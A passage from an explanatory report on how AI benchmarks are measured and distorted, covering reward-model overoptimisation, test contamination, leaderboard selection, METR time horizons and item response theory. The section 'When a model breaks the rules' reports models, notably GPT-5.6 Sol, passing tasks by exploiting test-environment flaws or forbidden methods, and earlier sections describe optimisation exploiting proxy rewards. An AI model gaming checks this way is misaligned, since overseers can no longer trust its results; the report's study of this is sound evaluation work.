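α measures the early gain, and β measures the damage that builds up as d grows. Both depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on. Setting each curve's slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per question. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5, which would take roughly 200 billion answers per question.

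Gao and colleagues chose the functional form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both delayed the fall in the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall in α to the regressional form and most of β to the extremal form, since a proxy that only added independent noise would never have made the gold score fall.

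A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares only two sizes of 2022 model, and Gao and colleagues considered both too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

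A larger problem is that the gold standard was itself a model. The experiment shows how a proxy diverges from the model that labelled its data, but it can't show whether that model matches what people want. Reward models may also judge more like one another than like people, in which case the gap between the proxy and human preferences would be wider than the one measured.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

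Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory limits the gain in true reward to an amount roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of KL and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Once KL exceeds about ln M, the data are insufficient to identify which of the remaining options is better, and further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

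They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root in particular is weaker. With noisy labels, plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, but the square root fitted the larger ones better.

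Either way, the gain grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer without a gold score could not do. They leave tests with real human preferences to future work.

### Exposure to the test

With public benchmarks, developers are the optimisers. The crudest way for a score to rise is for test items to appear in the training data. If a model can solve a share a of the items and has memorised the answers to a share x, spread evenly across the items it can and cannot solve, its score is a + x(1 − a). With x at 20%, a model that can solve 40% scores 52%, and one that can solve 90% scores 92%. The stronger model gains fewer points because it has fewer items left to gain, but two points still put it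 ahead of an unexposed model that can solve 91%, and the leading models are often that close.

Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation, but a developer can still train a model on the same *kind* of question. This isn't cheating, and it can improve the model's real ability on that task. The score then says less about everything else that people take the benchmark to represent. (Secrecy didn't visibly slow saturation either, though Akhtar and colleagues had only four private benchmarks to go on.)

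Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured this effect on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The researchers tested whether training on Arena data helps a model even though the questions are new every day, which should limit the gain from memorising old ones. They fine-tuned a model with a fixed training budget and varied the share of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit for other tasks.

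Companies had unequal access to that data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena allowed some companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Including entries on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images brings Meta's total to 43.

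One model, submitted twice under different names to test the effect of luck alone, got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would beat their average by about 20 points.

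Real versions of a model differ, which increases the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues' simulations give conflicting estimates of the overall effect. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. If ratings are normally distributed, the versions' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. The second estimate looks more plausible for versions of a single model, but I wouldn't rely on either.

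Part of such a gain reflects a real improvement in pleasing Arena voters. If the versions' true Arena ratings have a spread of 20 points and the error is 10, the regressional formula implies that 80% of the winner's lead over the average version should remain in a retest. Every developer also has to choose between candidates somehow. The harm to the leaderboard comes from the other 20%, and from comparing one company's best of 27 with another's only entry. It is also unclear whether a version that Arena voters prefer is better at anything else.

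Private testing also increases a company's exposure to the Arena's prompts. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They recommend that the Arena publish every result, with no retractions, and limit each company to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time. Readers could then see how many attempts it took to get the top score and correct for luck.

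### Developers who know what the test covers

*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, treats benchmarking as a game. An evaluator wants models to be good at everything society needs but knows only some of the relevant tasks. A developer, who may know of other tasks, trains whichever model will score highest.

One proof shows that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves something out, there is always some case in which the developer's best choice is not the best for society. The proof constructs this case by adding a missing task that matters enormously and that the top-scoring model handles badly. This worst case doesn't show that fixed benchmarks usually lead developers away from what is best for society.

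One proposed remedy is to draw the test at random from tasks the evaluator keeps private. The developer then has to train for everything that might come up. This can even encourage work on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they might be on the test. The loss to society is at most proportional to the difference between what the developer expects to be tested and what matters.

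Each round of testing reveals some of the tasks, however. In the model, if the evaluator reveals k of the F tasks per round, the limit on the loss after t rounds is proportional to kt/(kt + F). With 400 tasks and 50 rounds, that fraction is 11% if the evaluator reveals one task at a time and 50% if it reveals eight. But revealing fewer tasks makes each score noisier, and a score based on one task has about eight times the variance of a score based on eight.

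Drawing new tests from the same range of tasks doesn't solve this, because the developer gradually learns the range. The evaluator has to find out what the test misses, for example from users' complaints, and add it. Truong and colleagues simulated this with eight skills that they estimated from 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The evaluator at first knew only four of the skills. Without corrections, the loss from leakage kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With corrections, it peaked and then fell. The loss was small throughout, at around 0.006 or less in average task score.

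No real developers took part, and companies care about customers as well as leaderboards. The theory also depends on developers' beliefs, which are hard to measure. Outsiders can't check secret tests for faulty items like those that auditors found in SWE-bench. Adding tasks also takes work. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large academic benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers published hundreds each year.

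### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Even if optimisation inflates every score, the order of the models might still be right. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* distinguishes comparing methods under controlled conditions from judging what a particular model can do. A distortion that affects every entry equally makes the absolute scores wrong but leaves the comparison intact. Finished models can't be compared as if they were methods in a controlled experiment, because one may have been trained on the test data and another not. Schmon likewise argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark can support different conclusions about systems that were optimised differently.

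In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Paul predicts that rewording a benchmark's questions should preserve the ranking of models, but changing the structure of the task should make scores collapse. Across 264,761 reworded questions, agreement between the old and new rankings (Kendall's τ) was above 0.9, meaning that fewer than one pair of models in 20 changed order.

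That is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on exact wording. It is weaker evidence about the order of the top models, because the models vary so widely in ability that most pairs are easy to order. If the top four of the 20 models finished in reverse order and nothing else changed, only six of the 190 pairs would swap, and τ would still be 0.94. Paul also reports that two models with original scores of 100% differed about 40-fold in how sensitive they were to rewording.

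To examine a change of structure, Paul compares SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. The score fell from 93.9% on Verified to 77.8% on Pro, but the ranking stayed the same. This fits the claim, but the two benchmarks use similar tasks from public software projects, and audits found faulty tests in both. If both favour models that have seen the projects' code, they could produce the same wrong ranking.

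Paul's most dramatic example is the drop from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games that came out in March 2026. The two figures come from different models, so they don't show one model losing nearly all its ability when the puzzles changed. The tests also differ in task and scoring. ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver examples of a rule and asks for an answer, whereas ARC-AGI-3 makes it discover the rules by acting and penalises wasted moves by squaring the ratio of human actions to the model's. A model that finished every level but took 16 times as many actions as the human baseline would score about 0.4%. The example also can't show whether rankings survived, since the leading models all scored within half a point of zero on ARC-AGI-3.

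The low scores also didn't last, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the Standard harness. The initial drop was evidence that success on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to the new games, but weak evidence of a lasting limit. Scores may have recovered because models became better at exploring unfamiliar environments, or because developers learned to train for this kind of game once ARC Prize had published examples. Testing on private games rules out simple memorisation, but it can't distinguish between these explanations because the private games are the same kind as the published ones. Testing models on a new format before developers have had time to train for it would be more informative.

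## Measuring models by how long tasks take people

Many scores depend on other models. A win rate changes with the baseline model, and a filtered benchmark is hardest for the models used to filter it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses people as the reference instead. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a fitted curve predicts a given chance of success, usually 50%.

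An hour of human work is the same unit no matter which models are tested. But METR also needs tasks long enough to challenge the best models, accurate measurements of how long those tasks take people, and reliable scoring. All three have become harder to get as models have improved.

### From working time to a horizon

The current suite, which METR released in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When there are no usable times, someone with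 relevant expertise estimates the length.

A model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function and t is the time the task takes a person. The parameters h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two minutes has the same effect as going from one hour to two hours.

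The chance of success is 80% when β(log h − log t) equals log 4, which gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 4 hours, the 80% horizon is 1 hour when β is 1 but only about 24 minutes when β is 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in the length of tasks they can complete 80% of the time.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time people take predicts a model's average success rate well, but it leaves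 out much of what makes a particular task hard for the model.

### One scale for weak and strong models

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why measuring models by human task time caught on. Benchmarks saturate quickly, and each replacement starts a new scale, so nobody could draw a trend line across many years. No single benchmark had both questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and questions hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take a full working day, and placed them on one scale by how long they take people.

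The scale also has no fixed maximum, because METR can add longer tasks. METR fits each model's curve separately, so a new model's results don't change the horizons of older ones.

Adding tasks does change them, however. For the January 2026 update, METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also revised or removed some tasks, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily exploit them. It then remeasured 14 models, including these:

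| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

With the added tasks, the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The doubling time of the best horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. The new horizons generally lie within the old margins of error, and METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Some tasks that take people an hour suit models better than others, so the choice of tasks affects both the estimated horizons and their trend.

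### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could already do some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but with an interval that wide, the apparent jump could have been due to chance.

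In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much the result depends on the method of analysis. In one test, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task that takes people under 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The shape of the logistic curve causes this. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally failed them. The fitting procedure heavily penalises failures that the curve predicts are nearly impossible, so it produces a flatter curve. A flatter curve also falls more slowly across long tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain it, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When Barry removed the failures on short tasks, a steeper curve fitted better and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

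The 80% horizon moved the other way, from about 1 hour 10 minutes to just over 2 hours. From these pairs of horizons, β works out at about 0.6 for the real data and 0.95 for the altered data, which gives the following chances of success:

| Human length of task | Curve for the real results (12-hour horizon) | Curve with short tasks all solved (9-hour horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
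| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves nearly agree for four-hour tasks but differ by about 12 points at 30 hours, where the suite ends. A few mistakes on tasks that take people minutes can therefore change the model's estimated chance of completing a 30-hour task.

Among the models Barry checked, only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this test, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. METR had fixed a mistake earlier that month that worked in a similar way. Its fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, and removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

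Barry also tried other curves, including some that always allow some chance of a careless failure. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. One alternative, which gives every model the same slope, was best at predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Its better predictions are a good reason to prefer a figure below 12 hours, although all these estimates lie well within the original interval.

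The choice of tasks made an even bigger difference. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. When Barry used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The evidence suggests that exposure to the public tasks did not cause this. Nearly all of the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that involve making a program faster or more accurate, which is what RE-Bench mostly tests.

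Barry concludes that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Leaving out the public tasks removes RE-Bench entirely, so the private-only figure is based on a different mix of work and isn't necessarily a cleaner measurement of the same ability. Someone who thinks a software engineer's job includes a lot of optimisation would have reason to prefer the higher number.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the suite still has plenty of room for measuring 80% or 95% success. He is right that 80% horizons are further from the suite's longest tasks, and they are more relevant to anyone relying on a model's work. But METR calculates both the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

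Measuring horizons at higher success rates would also require a much better benchmark. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original research, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

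In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A few months later, the same problem affected the separate *Think Fast* suite, which measures how long a task a model can do without first writing a chain of thought. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, and the logistic curve no longer fitted well. The resulting estimate ranged from 8 minutes to an hour.

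### Errors in the human times

The curve also treats each task's human length as exact. To measure the error, Barry compared different people's times for the same task, and researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. He found that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. For a four-hour task, 80% of timings would therefore fall between roughly 80 minutes and 12 hours, and 80% of estimates between one hour and 16. Averaging several people's times reduces the error.

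The long tasks, which matter most for the best models, have the weakest data. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. People are expensive to hire for days at a time, and some don't finish the tasks.

The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, so these errors don't simply cancel out. The regression formula for top-scoring models applies here too, with logarithms of time in place of scores. Suppose the true lengths centre on one hour, and about two-thirds of them lie between 8 minutes and 7.4 hours. If a researcher estimates a task at 24 hours, with the typical error that Barry found, the best guess at its true length is about 12 hours, so a model that solves it gets credit for a task about twice as long as the one it probably completed.

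The tasks near a weaker model's horizon are in the middle of the suite, where overestimates and underestimates roughly balance. Barry's adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

The same errors push 80% horizons down. If a task recorded as taking one hour really takes four, a model that is good at one-hour tasks may fail it. If the task really takes 15 minutes, the model gains little, because it would probably have passed a one-hour task anyway.

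Barry used two methods to estimate the size of the effect. He first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Then he added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone.

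The second method is rough. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. He can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Still, both methods and the statistical argument suggest that the 12-hour estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

METR's conventions also affect the task lengths. Kwa notes that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would increase them by about 25%. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also increase them, but METR excludes those attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But the best engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, and so would anyone who already knew the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

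Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the stronger objection that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model can replace a typical programmer for an afternoon. It matters less for comparing models, since they are all measured against the same recorded times. If METR's workers were twice as fast as typical programmers on every task, all the horizons would be half as long as they should be, but the order of the models would stay the same.

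### Other kinds of work

A time horizon describes a model's ability on a particular kind of task. When METR applied the method to fields other than software, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. At those ratios, a model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 2.4 to 6 minutes when it has to find and click the right buttons. Horizons in the other fields have also grown roughly exponentially, but from different starting points.

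Sometimes the human effort a task takes is unrelated to how difficult it is for a model. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses real freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should reflect how long it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

Differences also appear within AI research. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the METR scale with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates on the METR scale were 41 and 33 times longer than the companies' figures.

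Naam derived his METR-scale figures from a general capability index that others had used to predict time horizons, which adds error. The workers also differ. METR times people who are new to a task, while company staff know their own code, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If that accounted for the full factor of ten, a gap of three or four times would remain. Messier tasks and stricter standards of success could explain the rest, but so could errors in the conversion. The comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean a researcher can hand over several hours of work, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the gap.

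### When a model breaks the rules

Human times set the difficulty of each task, but a program still decides whether a model has completed it. The suite therefore has the usual problem that poor work can pass its tests, and METR found in follow-up work that models did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole. A model can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a method the instructions forbid. METR searches for such cases with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Its standard rule is to count runs that passed in these ways as failures.

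When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected more rule-breaking than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
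| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR said it did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in half of its attempts at ten-hour tasks and succeeds in 60% of the others. Its success rate is 30% if the rule-breaking attempts count as failures, 60% if the evaluator discards them and 80% if they count as successes. Because the curve is flat, these moderate differences in success rate greatly change the 50% horizon, which would be about 2.4 hours, 20 hours or 100 hours with β at 0.6 and no other data.

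Each treatment also assumes something about what the model would have done if it had followed the rules. Counting the rule-breaking attempts as failures assumes that the model would never have succeeded, which probably understates its ability, while counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well as in its other attempts, but a model may be more likely to break the rules on tasks it finds hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for estimating the horizon.

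METR's standard rule is the most sensible of the three for measuring what a model can do by legitimate means. But it makes the score partly a measure of whether the model follows instructions, which can change with the wording of the prompt. A later model could get a much longer horizon just by breaking the rules less often. It would be cleanest to fix the flaws and run the tasks again, although a model that looks for shortcuts may find new ones.

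METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.) This is a reasonable way to judge one model when the measurement of that model has failed. However, a result that METR interpreted using the trend can't also be independent evidence that the trend has continued.

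### The long-run trend and the newer suite

Kwa defends the time horizon by arguing that the slope of the trend over several years matters more than any one model's figure and is much harder to get wrong. The original research found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the human times have a limited effect.

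The figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 support this. From March 2023 to February 2026, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, which is about 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only six hours, there was one fewer doubling and the doubling time was 5.2 months, which is still rapid growth.

Over a shorter period, the same error could change the conclusion. GPT-5.2 came out about two months before Opus 4.6, and its estimated horizon was about half as long. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 was really six hours and the estimate for GPT-5.2 was about right, there was no progress between them. Kwa also reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too long or too short, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in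 2025.

METR has also tried a scale that doesn't require pass-or-fail tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The six models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The metric counts partial progress and has no built-in maximum, but METR considers the human cost figure very uncertain. The figure comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort involved.

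On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a newer suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the new suite includes far longer tasks than the old one, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) relays a report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

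A working week is about 40 hours, well above the old suite's 16-hour limit, so longer tasks seem to have extended the scale. But the figure is second-hand and has no margin of error, and the lengths of the added tasks are at least partly estimates. The change of tasks could also explain why the doubling time fell from 131 days (4.3 months) to 3.6 months, since the previous change of suite shortened it by more.

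It is also less clear what a time horizon means for longer jobs. Kwa notes that the original tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager, and results on self-contained tasks can't distinguish between the two.

The open-ended tasks in the new suite test some of the judgement that automatically scored tasks leave out. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its own researchers marked the designs instead of scoring them automatically, and considered none of them useful.

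## Human difficulty ratings and difficulty estimated from models

METR's time horizon orders tasks by how long they take people, but most benchmark questions have no recorded human times. Researchers can instead estimate a question's difficulty from which models answer it correctly, or have people rate it before any model tries it. The estimate from models can change when the models change, while the human rating stays the same but may poorly predict which questions models get wrong.

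### Estimating difficulty from passes and failures

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of models together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, uses the logistic curve from the discussion of saturation, with θ for a model's ability and b for a question's difficulty. Both numbers are unknown at first, so a program starts with guesses, compares the predicted chances of success with the record of passes and failures, and adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the record as closely as possible.

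This may sound circular, but two questions can be compared without knowing how able the models are. Take only the models that solve exactly one of questions A and B. Under the Rasch model:

P(solves only A) / P(solves only B) = e^(b_B − b_A)

The ability θ appears in both probabilities and cancels out. If 240 models solve only A and 60 solve only B, the ratio is 4, so B is ln 4, or about 1.4 units, harder than A. If the Rasch model is right, estimates of this gap from weak models and from strong models should differ only by chance. But that is a strong assumption, because it means the gap between two questions is the same for every model.

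The predictions depend only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b). Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves the predictions unchanged, so whoever fits the model has to choose where to put zero.

### Linking benchmarks that share models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

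score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they vary widely. The unit of this scale is also arbitrary, since doubling every α and halving every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues settle both choices by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The gap of 1.05 can be compared with other gaps on the scale, but it would be wrong to say that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable.

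Models that have taken more than one benchmark provide the link between them. In this invented example, both slopes are 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | Not tested |
| Middle | 95% | 30% |
| New | Not tested | 70% |

The middle model's scores put it 2.94 units above the easy benchmark and 0.85 units below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3.79 units harder. This implies that the old model would score about 3% on the hard benchmark, and that the new model is 4.2 units ahead of the old one, even though the two were not tested on the same benchmark.

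The link is only as accurate as the scores used to estimate it. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of the easy benchmark's questions, and the middle model's true success rate is 98%. The real gap between the benchmarks is 4.74 units, but the errors in the key make it look almost one unit smaller. Such errors matter most when a model scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark.

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates continuously and reports on a different numerical scale. Such an index can track progress for much longer than a single benchmark can, because two leading models that both ace WinoGrande may still differ on FrontierMath, and that difference affects their index scores.

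The estimated difficulty of a benchmark can change even if its questions don't. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had done well on them. Nearly all the available scores came from the flat bottom of the curve, where it is hard to tell how far away the middle is. Scores from better models should improve the estimates, but a benchmark may then appear to have become easier.

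A single number per model also leaves out specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The relative difficulty of two benchmarks therefore depends partly on which developers' models are tested.

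Still, the capability estimates predicted METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. For whole models, a scale built from model scores largely agrees with one built from human working times. Both rise as models improve, which makes agreement more likely, and this agreement doesn't show that the same individual questions are difficult for people and models.

### Two questions that change places

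Here is an invented example in which people rate two questions from 0 to 5, and then two generations of models attempt them.

| Question | Human rating | Older models that pass | Newer models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letter "r" in a paragraph | 1 | 30% | 95% |
| Name the enzyme missing in a rare disease | 4 | 60% | 80% |

The counting question is the harder of the two questions for the older models and the easier for the newer ones, so no single pair of difficulties fits both generations. If the models within each generation are equally able, the difference is 1.25 units for the older models and 1.56 units for the newer ones.

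If a researcher pools the results, which question looks harder depends on the mix of models. With equal numbers from each generation, 62.5% of models pass the counting question and 70% pass the medical one, so counting looks harder. With twice as many newer models as older ones, about 73% pass each question, so they look equally hard. With an even larger share of newer models, the medical question looks harder.

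The human ratings are 1 and 4 throughout, but they give the wrong order for the older models and the right order for the newer ones. A human scale can therefore stay fixed as models change without predicting what is hard for them. It stays fixed almost by definition, provided nobody changes the ratings. Whether it predicts difficulty depends on evidence about particular models, and the answer could differ from one generation to the next.

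A fixed scale of human difficulty is useful even when it predicts model performance badly. A benchmark builder can use it to give each new edition the same mix of questions that people find easy and hard. A hospital can use it to check whether a model fails questions that any nurse could answer, since an average score would hide those failures.

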